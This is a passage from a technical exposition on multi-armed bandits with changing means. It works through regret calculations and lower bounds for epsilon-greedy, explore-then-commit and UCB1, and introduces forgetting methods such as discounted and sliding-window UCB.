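In JUMP, by contrast, the arm in use gets worse. Epsilon-greedy then gets new evidence about that arm in almost every round, but it has far more old evidence to outweigh. With ε = 0.1 and no noise in the rewards, it plays A about 4,750 times in the first half, at 0.7 each. A's empirical mean falls to 0.5 only after about 4,750 more plays at 0.3, which take the whole second half. The regret is about 1,000 for every ε, the same as the minimum for explore-then-commit. UCB also keeps all its old rewards, and Mendelson and Tadmor prove a linear lower bound on its regret as well.

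Continued exploration helps when the change comes early. In the epsilon-greedy problem, recovery takes about as long as the period before the breakpoint. If arm 2 improves after round 1,000, epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 switches to it around round 2,000 and has total regret of about 700. Explore-then-commit with m = 150 never switches, and its regret is about 4,575.

But 200 of the 700 comes from exploring after the recovery, and that part grows in proportion to T. A constant ε gives linear regret even when the means are fixed. Analyses for fixed means therefore often let ε shrink over time, a case the theorem doesn't cover. On the same problem, a shrinking ε would slow the recovery, because arm 2's new observations would arrive at a lower rate than its old zeros did.

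### Changes that cost little

One bad problem is enough to prove a worst-case theorem, so the theorem rules out a general guarantee but doesn't measure how much regret a typical change would cause. For explore-then-commit, the regret depends heavily on when the change happens. The next table keeps m = 500 and the means from JUMP, without noise, and varies the round after which A's mean falls from 0.7 to 0.3.

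| A falls after round | A's empirical mean at commitment | Arm chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 | B | 100 |
| 400 | 0.46 | B | 100 |
| 600 | 0.54 | A | 1,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | A | 1,900 |
| 5,000 | 0.70 | A | 1,100 |
| 9,000 | 0.70 | A | 300 |

If the fall comes before the middle of exploration, most of A's samples are from the new mean, and the algorithm makes the right choice for the rest of the horizon. The regret is then 100, the same as with no change. A fall near the end also adds little regret, because few rounds remain. Regret is large when the fall comes in the second half of exploration or soon after it, as in the one-breakpoint proof.

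The size of a change matters only if the change alters which arm is best. If A fell from 0.7 to 0.55 after round 5,000, B would still be worse, so committing to A would still be right and the regret would be 100. The same is true if both arms fall by the same amount. A brief reversal adds regret only while it lasts.

Explore-then-commit can be a reasonable choice for someone who has good reason to think the ranking of the arms will hold, or who plans to restart it from time to time. Otherwise, it risks a linear loss that a different algorithm can avoid. Mendelson and Tadmor point out that EXP3.S, an older algorithm, has regret of order √(KT ln(KT)) on every problem with at most one breakpoint.

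Committing is also less risky when the algorithm can learn how the rewards move. *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics* (2025) studies rewards that depend on a hidden system that changes over time. Its algorithm explores with random actions to estimate how that system evolves, then commits based on that estimate. This works only if the system keeps evolving by the same rules after exploration ends. In JUMP, an algorithm cannot predict the fall at round 5,001 from 1,000 rounds of exploration.

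## UCB after the means move: old samples and slow recovery

UCB1 keeps returning to every arm, so after any lasting change it eventually collects new rewards from all of them. But its empirical means weight all rewards equally, however old, so the new rewards have to outweigh the old ones. Recovery time depends mostly on which arm changed. If the arm UCB1 has been playing gets worse, recovery can take about as long as the good period lasted, but if another arm gets better, a few dozen rounds may be enough.

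### Play counts without noise

Suppose again that each play returns exactly the arm's current mean. A play shrinks the arm's bonus by about bonus/(2n) and moves its empirical mean by (reward − empirical mean)/(n + 1). The index therefore falls unless the reward exceeds the empirical mean by more than about half the bonus.

UCB1 always plays the arm with the highest index, so as long as each play lowers that arm's index, the indices stay almost equal. The play counts then follow from simple algebra. Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024) use this near-equality in *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* to prove that, with fixed means and normally distributed rewards, the real play counts on long horizons are close to the noiseless ones with high probability. Their proof doesn't cover moving means, so for JUMP and DRIFT the noiseless counts only approximate those of a run with random rewards.

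In the first half of JUMP, equal indices mean that

0.7 + √(2 ln t / n_A) = 0.5 + √(2 ln t / n_B), with n_A + n_B = t,

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of times UCB1 has played each arm. Han and colleagues write the solution in a form that gives the worse arm's count directly:

n_B = n_A / (1 + 0.2 √n_A / √(2 ln t))².

At round 5,000 this gives 4,748 plays of A and 252 of B. A's bonus is 0.06 and B's is 0.26, so both indices are 0.76. The 252 plays of B add about 50 to the regret, so up to this point UCB1's regret is consistent with its proven bound.

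### The JUMP example

After round 5,000, A's reward is 0.3. Every new reward is below A's empirical mean, so playing A still lowers its index, and UCB1 continues to keep the two arms' indices nearly equal. If UCB1 plays A another x times by the last round, A's empirical mean is 0.3 + 0.4 × 4,748/(4,748 + x), and B has 5,252 − x plays in total. Setting the two indices equal at t = 10,000 gives x of about 3,060, so UCB1 plays the worse arm in about 61% of the rounds after the jump.

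| Rounds | Plays of A | A's empirical mean at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 5,001–6,000 | 808 | 0.64 |
| 6,001–7,000 | 716 | 0.60 |
| 7,001–8,000 | 613 | 0.58 |
| 8,001–9,000 | 510 | 0.56 |
| 9,001–10,000 | 416 | 0.54 |

UCB1 played B about once every 60 rounds just before the fall, and it plays B about once every seven rounds immediately afterwards. But in the last thousand rounds it still plays A more than 40% of the time. A's empirical mean ends at 0.54, still higher than B's 0.5, although A has been worse for 5,000 rounds. UCB1 plays B in the second half only because B has the larger bonus.

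Playing A after the jump adds about 610 to the regret, for a total of about 660. That is better than explore-then-commit, whose regret in JUMP is at least 1,000 for every choice of m. UCB1's static regret is about −340, so it earns more than playing either arm throughout would.

UCB's advantage over explore-then-commit depends on when A's mean falls. This table uses the means from JUMP and changes only the round after which A falls.

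| A falls after round | Regret of UCB1 | Regret of explore-then-commit, m = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 290 | 1,900 |
| 5,000 | 660 | 1,100 |
| 9,000 | 235 | 300 |

When the mean of the arm it favors falls early, UCB1 has few old rewards to outweigh and many rounds left to do so. A late fall leaves it almost no time to recover, but also few rounds in which to lose reward.

### Why the cost doesn't depend much on the size of the fall

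Ignore the bonuses for a moment and suppose that UCB1 switches arms when the empirical means cross. An arm has n old plays at a high mean h, its rival has a mean of r, and the arm's mean then drops to a low value l. The empirical mean reaches r after x new plays, where

x = n (h − r)/(r − l).

Each of those plays loses r − l, so together they lose n(h − r), which equals what the arm gained over its rival while it was the better one. This total doesn't depend on l, because a deeper fall increases the loss per play but pulls the empirical mean down faster, and the two effects cancel exactly.

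In JUMP, n(h − r) is 4,748 × 0.2, or about 950. Because the means lie the same distance above and below 0.5, A needs as many new plays as it had old ones to bring its empirical mean down to 0.5. In practice it needs fewer, because B has been played much less and its larger bonus makes up part of the difference. A fall to 0.3 adds about 610 to the regret after the jump, and a fall to 0 adds about 830, both below 950. After a very small fall, the horizon may end before the empirical means cross, so the loss is smaller still.

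The help from the bonuses fades as the horizon grows. If the jump always comes halfway, the same algebra gives:

| Horizon T | Plays of A after the jump | Share of the second half | Total regret | Regret divided by T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,060 | 61% | 660 | 0.066 |
| 100,000 | 37,900 | 76% | 7,670 | 0.077 |
| 1,000,000 | 431,600 | 86% | 86,400 | 0.086 |

The regret per round rises towards 0.1, the loss from playing A throughout the second half. To see how fast, let z be the number of times UCB1 has played B by the end. A's empirical mean is then about 0.2z/T above B's, and on a long horizon A's bonus is negligible. B's bonus has to cover the difference, so

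√(2 ln T / z) ≈ 0.2 z / T.

The solution z grows like T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. B's share of the rounds therefore shrinks towards zero, roughly like 1/T^(1/3), even though B is the better arm in half of them. UCB1's regret in JUMP tends to T/10, which is also the regret of explore-then-commit after its exploration phase.

### The DRIFT example

In DRIFT, the average of A's past means falls half as fast as its current mean. If an algorithm played A in every round, A's empirical mean would fall to B's 0.5 only in the last round.

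With 10,000 rounds, B's bonus again moves some of the plays earlier. Computing the indices in steps over the horizon gives about 4,360 plays of A in the first half, when A is the better arm, and 2,760 in the second half, when A is worse. In each successive thousand rounds after the crossing, A is played about 760, 670, 560, 440 and 325 times.

Total regret is about 290, of which 60 comes from playing B too early and 230 from playing A too late. Most of the late plays occur soon after the crossing, when the gap is still small, so regret on DRIFT is less than half that on JUMP even though the total variation is the same. Explore-then-commit with m = 500 had a regret of about 590.

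On longer horizons UCB1 comes closer to playing A in every round. The gap after the crossing averages 0.1 over half the horizon, so regret approaches 0.05T, which is smaller than JUMP's 0.1T but still linear. Slower drift doesn't help if the horizon grows in proportion, because the number of old rewards grows as fast as the time available to outweigh them.

### Falling favourites and rising rivals

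JUMP and DRIFT both involve a fall in the mean of the arm that UCB1 plays most. In *Change Point Detection and Meta-Bandits for Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, Hartland, Baskiotis and colleagues (2007) distinguish three types of change: the best arm's mean changes but that arm remains best; the best arm's mean drops and another arm becomes best; or the best arm's mean stays the same and another arm's mean rises above it. They study the first two and leave the third for later work.

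For UCB1 the third type is often much cheaper than the second. Change JUMP so that A stays at 0.7 throughout and B rises from 0.5 to 0.9 after round 5,000. The gap is again 0.2 in every round, and the best arm again changes halfway. UCB1 has played B only 252 times, and three things now happen:

1. UCB1 returns to B within about 60 rounds. While it plays A, A's bonus shrinks and the ln t raises B's bonus, until B's index is the larger one.
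2. The first new reward is 0.9, which is 0.4 above B's empirical mean. Half of B's bonus is only 0.13, so this play raises B's index instead of lowering it. The empirical mean goes up by 0.0016 and the bonus goes down by 0.0005.
3. B's index is now further ahead, so UCB1 plays B again, and the next reward raises the index again. UCB1 plays B in every remaining round.

The rise adds at most about 12 to the regret, compared with about 610 for the fall in JUMP. If the mean of the arm UCB1 pulls most falls, each new reward barely changes that arm's estimate, because the estimate already averages thousands of old rewards. An arm whose mean rises has only a few hundred old rewards, and UCB1 can switch to it once its index starts to climb.

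Random rewards make the recovery less predictable. If B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, the first new reward has a one-in-ten chance of being 0. B's index then drops by about 0.0025, and UCB1 needs roughly 290 rounds to return to B. Several bad rewards in a row would cause a longer delay, but a quick switch is more likely.

The wait before UCB1 tries a neglected arm again also grows with time. With the same gap of 0.2, it is about 60 rounds near round 5,000 and about 7,500 near round 500,000. Hartland and colleagues note that this wait increases with both the arm's gap and the number of times UCB1 has already played the arm. UCB1 can therefore take a long time to detect an improvement in an arm that was far behind.

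In *Multi-Armed Bandits with Non-Stationary Means*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes, Jones, Brennan and colleagues (2021) ran UCB on a problem where one mean falls as the other rises. One arm has all the reward in the first half of the horizon, and the other has all of it in the second half. UCB's estimate of the arm that rose soon matched the new mean, but its estimate of the arm that fell did not. Regret climbed after the halfway point, and by the end UCB had played the two arms about equally often. Jones and colleagues attribute the problem to standard bandit algorithms never forgetting old information.

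### What UCB1 did in simulations

Garivier and Moulines first tested UCB1 in a simulation with 10,000 rounds and three arms, each with rewards of 0 or 1. The probability of a reward of 1 is always 0.5 for arm 1 and 0.3 for arm 2. For arm 3 it starts at 0.4, rises to 0.9 at round 3,000 and drops back to 0.4 at round 5,000. Arm 3 is therefore the best choice for those 2,000 rounds, and arm 1 is the best choice before and after. They used a bonus of √(ln t / (2n)), half the size of the standard one.

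UCB1 had the lowest regret of the four algorithms at the start. It reacted quickly when arm 3 improved because, as Garivier and Moulines explain, the confidence interval for that arm was still very loose. After arm 3 fell back, UCB1 took a very long time to play arm 1 again. Two algorithms that forget old rewards found the best arm sooner after the breakpoints.

Without noise, UCB1 would have played arm 3 about 210 times by round 3,000, with a bonus of 0.14, and would be returning to it about every 37 rounds. The first reward of 0.9 would be enough to make it keep playing arm 3. By round 5,000, arm 3 would have about 2,190 plays and an empirical mean of 0.85. Even after 5,000 more plays at 0.4, its index would be 0.56 against 0.54 for arm 1, so UCB1 would never go back to arm 1 within the horizon and would lose 0.1 in each of the last 5,000 rounds. Arm 3 was 0.4 better than arm 1 for 2,000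 rounds and only 0.1 worse afterwards, so by the formula n(h − r)/(r − l), the effect of the good period on its average takes far longer than 5,000 rounds to wear off.

In their second simulation, arm 2's mean reward stays at 0.5 and arm 1's is 0.5 + 0.4 cos(6πRt/T), where the constant R sets the number of cycles. Arm 1's mean swings smoothly between 0.9 and 0.1, so the best arm changes twice in each cycle. The two algorithms that forget old rewards followed the cycles, while UCB1 failed to identify the current best arm and had larger regret.

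An average over the full history is a poor estimate of a mean that moves in cycles. Arm 1 averages exactly 0.5 over a whole cycle, the same as arm 2. If an algorithm played arm 1 in every round, the arm's empirical mean would stay within about 0.05 of 0.5 after the first cycle, while its current mean kept swinging by 0.4 either way. The empirical mean would also lag, staying above 0.5 in the first half of each cycle, whereas arm 1 is better in the first and last quarters. UCB1 doesn't play arm 1 in every round, so its empirical mean for the arm differs, but it also averages over all the cycles so far.

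Hartland and colleagues measured the cost on a larger scale. They used a simulator of a news website in which an algorithm chooses which of five stories to show a visitor, and each click is a reward. They ran UCBT, a version of UCB1 with a smaller bonus for arms whose rewards vary little, for a million rounds and averaged the regret over 100 runs:

| Type of visitor | Regret of UCBT (clicks) |
|---|---|
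| Constant interests | 400 |
| Weekly pattern with small, short disturbances | 21,600 |
| Best story changes frequently | 32,600 |
| Best story changes after long intervals | 53,100 |
| Mainly daily pattern | 60,200 |
| Mainly weekly pattern | 62,200 |

UCBT's regret was at least 50 times as high for every changing visitor as for the constant one. Hartland and colleagues call the cause "inertia", meaning that the algorithm takes a long time to adjust its estimates after a stable period. For one of the visitors, the regret curve rises each time the interests change and then flattens as UCBT adjusts. Regret was lower for the visitor whose favourite story changes often than for the one whose favourite changes after long intervals. We would expect this if long stable periods build up more old data to outweigh, although the two visitors' click probabilities may also differ in other ways.

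### One breakpoint that locks UCB onto the wrong arm

A rising arm attracts UCB because its index climbs with each play. The climb doesn't depend on the arm being the best one, and Mendelson and Tadmor use this to prove a linear lower bound. Their first version of the theorem concerns UCB with ln T in place of ln t, so that the index of an arm doesn't move while UCB is playing other arms. They build a problem with K arms, no noise and a single breakpoint:

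1. For the first Kc rounds, every arm pays 0. The empirical means are all 0 and only the bonuses differ, so UCB always plays the arm with the fewest plays. After Kc rounds it has played each arm exactly c times. It has no regret so far, because all the arms are equally good.
2. At that point every arm has the same index, √(2 ln T / c). Call this value δ.
3. From the next round until the end, arm 1 pays 1 and every other arm pays δ.
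4. UCB breaks the tie at random, so with probability 1 − 1/K it plays one of the arms that pay only δ.
5. That arm's index rises, and UCB keeps playing it until the end.

Step 5 needs a proof. Suppose UCB has played the wrong arm x times since the breakpoint, and write r for √(c/(c + x)), which lies between 0 and 1. The arm's total reward is δx over c + x plays, so its empirical mean is δ(1 − r²). Its bonus is √(2 ln T / (c + x)), which equals δr. The index is therefore

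δ(1 − r²) + δr = δ(1 + r − r²).

Since r is below 1, r² is smaller than r and the wrong arm's index is above δ. Every other arm's index is still exactly δ, so UCB plays the wrong arm again, and the same argument applies in the next round. UCB never receives the reward of 1 from arm 1, because the rewards it does receive never lead it to try that arm.

When UCB picks the wrong arm first, it loses 1 − δ in each of the T − Kc remaining rounds. The expected regret is therefore at least

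(1 − 1/K)(T − Kc)(1 − δ).

The length of the opening phase has to strike a balance. A small c leaves more rounds in which UCB can lose, but it also makes δ large, so that each round loses less. The best c is roughly proportional to T^(2/3). With a suitable choice, the regret is at least

(1 − 1/K) T × [1 − (2K ln T / T)^(1/3)] × [1 − (4K ln T / T)^(1/3)].

If T is larger than 32K ln T, the first bracket is above 0.6 and the second is above 0.5, so the regret exceeds 0.3(1 − 1/K)T. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, this condition is easily met, and the full expression gives a regret of at least 3,400. As T grows, both brackets approach 1 and the regret approaches (1 − 1/K)T, which is as bad as the one-breakpoint result for explore-then-commit.

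### A worked example with 1,000 rounds

With T = 1,000 and K = 2, a suitable value is c = 96. Both arms give a reward of 0 for the first 192 rounds, and each is played 96 times, so both indices are then 0.379. From round 193, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 and arm 2 gives 0.38, slightly more than the 0.379 that the proof requires.

Suppose the tie goes to arm 2. Its empirical mean rises from 0 to 0.004 and its bonus falls from 0.379 to 0.377, so its index is now 0.381, just ahead of arm 1's 0.379. After 288 more plays at the new reward, arm 2's empirical mean is 0.285 and its bonus is 0.19, so its index is about 0.47. By round 1,000, the empirical mean is 0.34, the bonus is 0.12 and the index is 0.46. The index never falls back to 0.379.

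UCB therefore loses 0.62 in each of the last 808 rounds, or 501 in total. If the random tie-break in round 193 had picked arm 1, the first reward of 1 would have raised that arm's index in the same way, and UCB would have lost nothing. Each outcome has probability one half, so the expected regret is about 250, or a quarter of the horizon. A fixed rule for breaking ties would not help, because the reward of 1 could then be on the arm that the rule doesn't pick, and UCB would be certain to lose the full 501.

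The rewards in this example have no noise, and adding noise would reduce the risk that UCB gets stuck on arm 2. If arm 2 gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.38 and 0 otherwise, then 62% of the time its first play after the breakpoint would give 0. Its index would then fall below arm 1's, and UCB would play arm 1, get a reward of 1 and stay there. UCB could still get stuck if arm 2 had a lucky start.

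### Why ln t does not help

Mendelson and Tadmor show that UCB with ln t in the bonus also fails on the same problem, with the same c and δ. The ln t term makes arm 1's index rise, but the index does not overtake arm 2's soon enough to prevent the failure.

The reason is that ln t raises both bonuses. What matters is the difference between them, which is what pulls UCB1 back towards the neglected arm. With ln t, the neglected arm's bonus in round t is √(2 ln t / c), and the other arm's bonus is smaller by

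√(2 ln t / c) × (1 − r).

Since t is never larger than T, this difference is at most δ(1 − r). The wrong arm's lead in empirical mean is δ(1 − r²), which is larger, so UCB1 stays on the wrong arm, just as UCB did with ln T in the bonus. During the opening phase all rewards are 0, so UCB1 plays the arms equally often, as before.

In the worked example, arm 1's index with ln t rises from 0.33 in round 193 to 0.38 in round 1,000. Arm 2's index starts just above arm 1's and reaches 0.46. If the game continued past round 1,000 with the same rewards, arm 1's index would catch up at around round 6,300. UCB1 would then play arm 1, receive a reward of 1 and keep playing it. By then, UCB1 would have lost about 3,800 in reward.

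The theorem still holds for a horizon of 7,000 rounds or more, because the problem on which UCB1 does badly is different for each horizon. For a longer horizon, that problem has a longer opening phase of zeros and a smaller δ, so the neglected arm's index rises too slowly to catch up before the end. UCB1 may recover from any particular breakpoint given enough time, but every sufficiently long horizon has a breakpoint from which it doesn't recover in time.

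## Why rare exploration must miss some changes

Mendelson and Tadmor tailored their problems to particular algorithms, so a different algorithm might do well on them. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Switching Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2011; preprint 2008) proves a limit that applies to every bandit algorithm. If an algorithm explores so rarely that it loses little while the means are fixed, it loses a lot on some problem with at most two breakpoints.

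An algorithm that plays arm B 100 times in 10,000 rounds leaves at least one run of 99 rounds in which it never plays B. If B became the best arm at the start of that run and returned to its old mean at the end, the algorithm would receive exactly the same rewards as if B had never changed. When rewards are random, though, nobody can predict where the long runs will fall, so the proof puts the change at a random place and works out how much the algorithm could learn from a few plays of B.

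### How much one play reveals

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how easy it is to tell two probability distributions apart. If the rewards come from a distribution P and the alternative is Q, it is

D(P, Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible rewards x. The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is how many times likelier the reward x is under P than under Q. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, so it is the average strength of the evidence that one reward gives for P over Q. It is zero if the two distributions are the same.

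Suppose arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and the alternative is that this probability is 0.9. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the alternative probability is 0.55, the divergence is only 0.005, so it takes about 100 plays to get as much evidence as one play provides in the first case.

The proof uses two properties of the divergence. First, it adds up over plays. If two problems differ only in B's mean during certain rounds, the total divergence between them is the divergence per play times the expected number of plays of B in those rounds. Second, by Pinsker's inequality, if the total divergence is D, the probability of any event differs between the two problems by at most √(D/2).

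### The window argument

In the first half of JUMP, the mean rewards are 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B. If these means stayed fixed for all 10,000 rounds, an algorithm that played B 100 times on average would have a regret of 20.

1. Cut the horizon into 100 windows of 100 rounds. The algorithm plays B about once per window on average.
2. Pick one window at random and raise B's mean to 0.9 in that window only. B is now better than A by 0.2 inside the window, and everything else is the same as before.
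3. The algorithm can detect the change only by playing B inside the window. It does so about once, so the divergence between the fixed problem and the changed one averages 0.51.
4. By Pinsker's inequality, the change shifts the probability of any event by at most √(0.51/2), or about 0.5. The algorithm played B in about one of the window's 100 rounds when nothing changed, so it plays B in at most about 52 of them after the change.
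5. It plays A in the other 48 or more and loses 0.2 each time, so its expected regret on the changed problem is at least about 9.7.

The bound is no weaker if the algorithm plays B more often in some windows than in others, because the shift in step 4 depends on a square root, and the average of several square roots is never more than the square root of the average.

The window length involves a trade-off. In a longer window, the algorithm has more to lose but also more chances to notice the change. Let N be the expected number of plays of B when nothing changes, α the divergence per play, and δ B's lead over A during the window. With 2αN windows, the divergence per window is 1/2, and the algorithm plays a worse arm for nearly half of the window. Its regret is then at least about

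δT / (4αN).

If B's gap in the fixed problem is Δ, the regret there is at least ΔN. Replacing N gives the general result:

regret when B changes ≥ C × T / (regret when nothing changes).

C depends on the reward distributions but not on T or the algorithm, and is about 0.02 in the example. Garivier and Moulines choose the window length that gives the largest bound, which changes C but not how the bound grows with T. Their theorem does not cover algorithms that play B only a few times, which would probably miss even a very long change, or algorithms that play B in a large share of all rounds, which already have linear regret when nothing changes.

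Jones and colleagues reproduce a shorter proof from Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook, for two arms with normally distributed rewards. The proof puts the change in the window where the algorithm plays B least, instead of in a random window. Jones and colleagues state that regret is at least T/(22R) on long horizons, where R is the regret when nothing changes. The constant 22 does not depend on the gap because B rises by about twice the gap, and the divergence between two normal distributions grows with the square of the distance between their means.

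### The price of logarithmic regret

UCB1's regret grows only like log T when the means are fixed. Any algorithm with this property must have regret of at least order T/log T on some problem with two breakpoints. The next table uses UCB1's noiseless play counts for means of 0.7 and 0.5, with B's mean rising to 0.9 in one window.

| Horizon T | Plays of B if nothing changes | Regret if nothing changes | Lower bound on regret if B changes |
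|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 310 | 62 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 656 | 131 | 149 |
| 100,000,000 | 915 | 183 | 10,700 |

At 10,000 rounds the bound is too small to matter, because UCB1's regret is far more than 3 even without a change. At 100 million rounds, the bound is nearly 60 times the regret on the fixed problem.

The theorem also limits algorithms that explore more. An algorithm's regret when nothing changes and its regret when something might change multiply to at least CT, so no algorithm can keep both below √(CT). In the example, √(CT) is 14 for 10,000 rounds and 140 for a million.

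To see where the square root comes from, suppose an algorithm plays B once every s rounds and needs ten plays to detect that B has improved. If nothing changes, these checks add 0.2T/s regret over T rounds. If B's mean rises to 0.9 and stays there, the algorithm takes 10s rounds to react, which adds 2s regret. The product of the two regrets is 0.4T for every s, so reducing one increases the other. With 10,000 rounds and s = 200, the checks add only 10, but reacting to the change adds 400. With s = 32, each adds about 63. If the horizon is 100 times as long, the best s and both regrets are ten times as large.

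A bound of order √T also exists for fixed means, but there the hard problem changes with the horizon. Garivier and Moulines explain that its gap shrinks roughly like 1/√T, so the arms are always nearly impossible to tell apart. In the window argument, the gap stays at 0.2 for every horizon, and the regret comes from not knowing when to explore.

EXP3.S comes within a factor of about √(log T) of the √T limit when the number of breakpoints is fixed and known in advance. The limit rises with the number of changes, and Jones and colleagues give it as order √(KLT) for K arms and L changes. The dependence on L comes from repeating the argument over L blocks of T/L rounds. Each block can add about √(T/L) regret, for a total of about √(LT).

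### Why better forgetting would not help

This problem is separate from stale averages. An algorithm could forget perfectly, dropping all older rewards from an arm as soon as it receives one from that arm after a breakpoint. In the window argument, it would still do no better than an algorithm that never forgets, unless it played B inside the window. If it doesn't, it has no rewards from B during the change. Every reward it has from B came from a mean of 0.5, so B's drift bias is zero both before and after the window, and there are no stale rewards to drop.

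More exploration doesn't fix stale averages either. Epsilon-greedy keeps sampling every arm and still has linear regret. An algorithm for changing means must play neglected arms often enough and give less weight to their old rewards. Algorithms based on UCB can do both by forgetting old rewards, which lowers an arm's play count and so raises its bonus.

### Why UCB does worse than the bound

The theorem gives a minimum regret, so UCB's linear regret on Mendelson and Tadmor's problem doesn't contradict it. UCB loses more than the minimum partly because of when it explores. The window argument uses only the total number of plays of B. An algorithm could spread those plays evenly over the horizon, but UCB1 makes most of them early. With a gap of 0.2, it goes about 7,500 rounds between plays of B near round 500,000. If B rose to 0.9 just after one play and fell back just before the next, UCB1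 would add about 1,500 to its regret without seeing a reward from the new mean. That is ten times the bound in the table for a million rounds. The wait grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds played, so the loss from a badly timed change is linear in T.

Old rewards can also cause UCB to neglect an arm. In Mendelson and Tadmor's problem, UCB starts to neglect the best arm only after the breakpoint. Mendelson and Tadmor distinguish their approach from "infrequent-sampling" arguments, which change the rewards of an arm that the algorithm already plays rarely, because they explain how the algorithm comes to play the arm so rarely.

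### Changes that show up without exploration

The window argument works only if an arm can change without the algorithm seeing it. In the *full-information* setting, the algorithm sees every arm's reward in every round. Wei, Hong and Lu, in *Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments* (2016), compare this setting with bandit feedback when the number of changes and the total variance of the rewards over the whole horizon both stay below a constant. The regret can then stay below a constant with full information, but under bandit feedback it must grow with T, even if the total movement of the means is limited too.

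In some problems, the learner can detect changes through ordinary play. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (Madhusudanarao and Singh, 2026) studies a controller that adjusts a system's input to keep its output as steady as possible. With the right settings, only random disturbances remain in the output. If the system changes, the old settings no longer suit it and the output fluctuates more. The controller averages recent squared outputs and explores again to learn new settings if the average exceeds a threshold. With high probability, its regret is at most of order (C + 1) log T, where C is here the number of changes.

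Madhusudanarao and Singh contrast this with bandits, where an arm can change unobserved. Their guarantee requires each change to increase the output's fluctuations by at least a known amount, and changes to be far enough apart. The second half of JUMP resembles their setting because the arm in use gets worse and the fall shows up in its rewards. If B improves while the algorithm is playing A, the rise does not show up in the rewards the algorithm observes.

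### Settling for an arm that is good enough

An algorithm that only needs a good enough arm can ignore changes in the arms it isn't playing. In *satisficing*, the user sets a threshold S, such as a target service level for a warehouse. The regret in each round is the amount by which the chosen arm's mean falls short of S, or zero if it doesn't. Zhang, Zhu and Xie study this regret when the means change in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*. They assume that at least one arm is above the threshold at all times.

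If the means are fixed, the total satisficing regret can stay below a constant however long the horizon is. A simple algorithm by Michel and colleagues achieves this by playing the arm with the highest empirical mean if that mean is at least the threshold S, and a random arm otherwise. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, arm A has mean 0.7, arm B has mean 0.5, and S is 0.6. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that B's average is 0.6 or more after n plays is at most exp(−0.02n). Summed over all n, this is about 50, so the expected number of times the algorithm plays B because of a lucky average is at most about 50. The same calculation for unlucky averages of A allows about 50 more random plays of B. Each play of B falls 0.1 short of the threshold, so the expected total regret is at most about 10 for any horizon.

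UCB can't stop exploring in this way because it has to compare the arms with each other, whereas the satisficing algorithm compares each arm with a known number.

An algorithm given the breakpoints in advance could restart at each one, and its regret would be proportional to the number of stationary segments, L. But Zhang and colleagues prove that when the breakpoints are unknown, even one change is enough to make the regret grow with T. With L ≥ 2 segments, the best achievable regret is of order L log T. Their hard problems have two arms, one Δ above the threshold and one Δ below it, which swap places at every breakpoint.

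In these problems the algorithm can detect the change because the arm it is playing falls below the threshold. But a good arm can also have a run of bad rewards, so an algorithm that reacts too quickly will keep abandoning good arms, and it has more chances to do so over a long horizon. To keep false alarms rare over T rounds, it has to wait for about log T/Δ² rewards, each of which adds Δ to its regret if the arm really has fallen.

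The proof makes this precise with Fano's lemma, a result from information theory. If a change is equally likely to have happened at any of n times, identifying the right one with reasonable probability requires information of order log n. For a single change, Zhang and colleagues show that gathering this information incurs regret, because a reward gives information about the time of the change only to the extent that the algorithm might be playing the wrong arm. Locating the change therefore incurs regret of order log n/Δ, and n can grow almost in proportion to T.

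Their algorithm achieves the same growth rate. It plays the arms in turn until one is clearly above the threshold, then plays that arm while checking the averages of its latest 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rewards. It goes back to exploring when any of these averages is clearly below the threshold. Because the short averages contain few old rewards, the algorithm doesn't take long to react to a change.

The loss from a change also grows logarithmically with the horizon outside bandits. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) considers a learner that tracks a changing mean, with squared error as its loss. The proof also divides the horizon into windows in which the change might happen, and shows that S changes (S is the number of changes here) add at least order S log(T/S) to the total loss.

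Zhang and colleagues prove that constant satisficing regret is still possible if one arm stays above the threshold throughout and no arm ever falls from above it to below it. They remark, without giving a proof, that these conditions are not necessary. Under them, Michel and colleagues' algorithm works unchanged. The average for an improving arm may be too low, but this does no harm because there is always another good arm to play. Stale samples are dangerous here only when they make a bad arm look good, which can happen only if that arm used to be good.

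## Algorithms that forget: discounting, sliding windows and restarts

Forgetting, which means dropping old observations or shrinking their weight, addresses both of UCB1's problems with changing means: stale averages and neglected arms.

### Discounted UCB

Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed *discounted UCB* at a workshop in 2006, and Garivier and Moulines later proved a regret bound for it. The user picks a discount factor γ slightly below 1, and a reward that is s rounds old gets the weight γˢ. The index is

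weighted mean of the arm's rewards + 2√(ξ ln n / N),

where N is the total weight of the arm's own plays, n is the total weight of all plays, and ξ is a constant just above 1/2. If γ is 1 and ξ is 1/2, this is exactly UCB1's index.

The weights of all plays add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the algorithm's memory in rounds. With γ = 0.9975, the memory is 400 rounds. A reward from 400 rounds ago has weight 0.37, and one from 2,000 rounds ago has weight 0.007.

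Discounting changes an arm's weighted mean only when the algorithm plays that arm. While the arm goes unplayed, all its weights shrink by the same factor, so the mean stays the same and only N falls. After 400 rounds without a play, N is down to 37% of its old value and the bonus is about 65% larger. The growing bonus leads the algorithm to play the arm again, and the new rewards update the stale mean.

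### Sliding-window UCB

Garivier and Moulines introduced a blunter method, *sliding-window UCB*, which ignores everything older than the last τ rounds. Its index is

mean of the arm's rewards in the window + √(ξ ln min(t, τ) / n),

where n now counts only the arm's plays inside the window. Setting ξ = 2 gives UCB1's bonus, with the logarithm capped at ln τ. The algorithm has to store its last τ choices and rewards, while discounted UCB needs only two numbers per arm.

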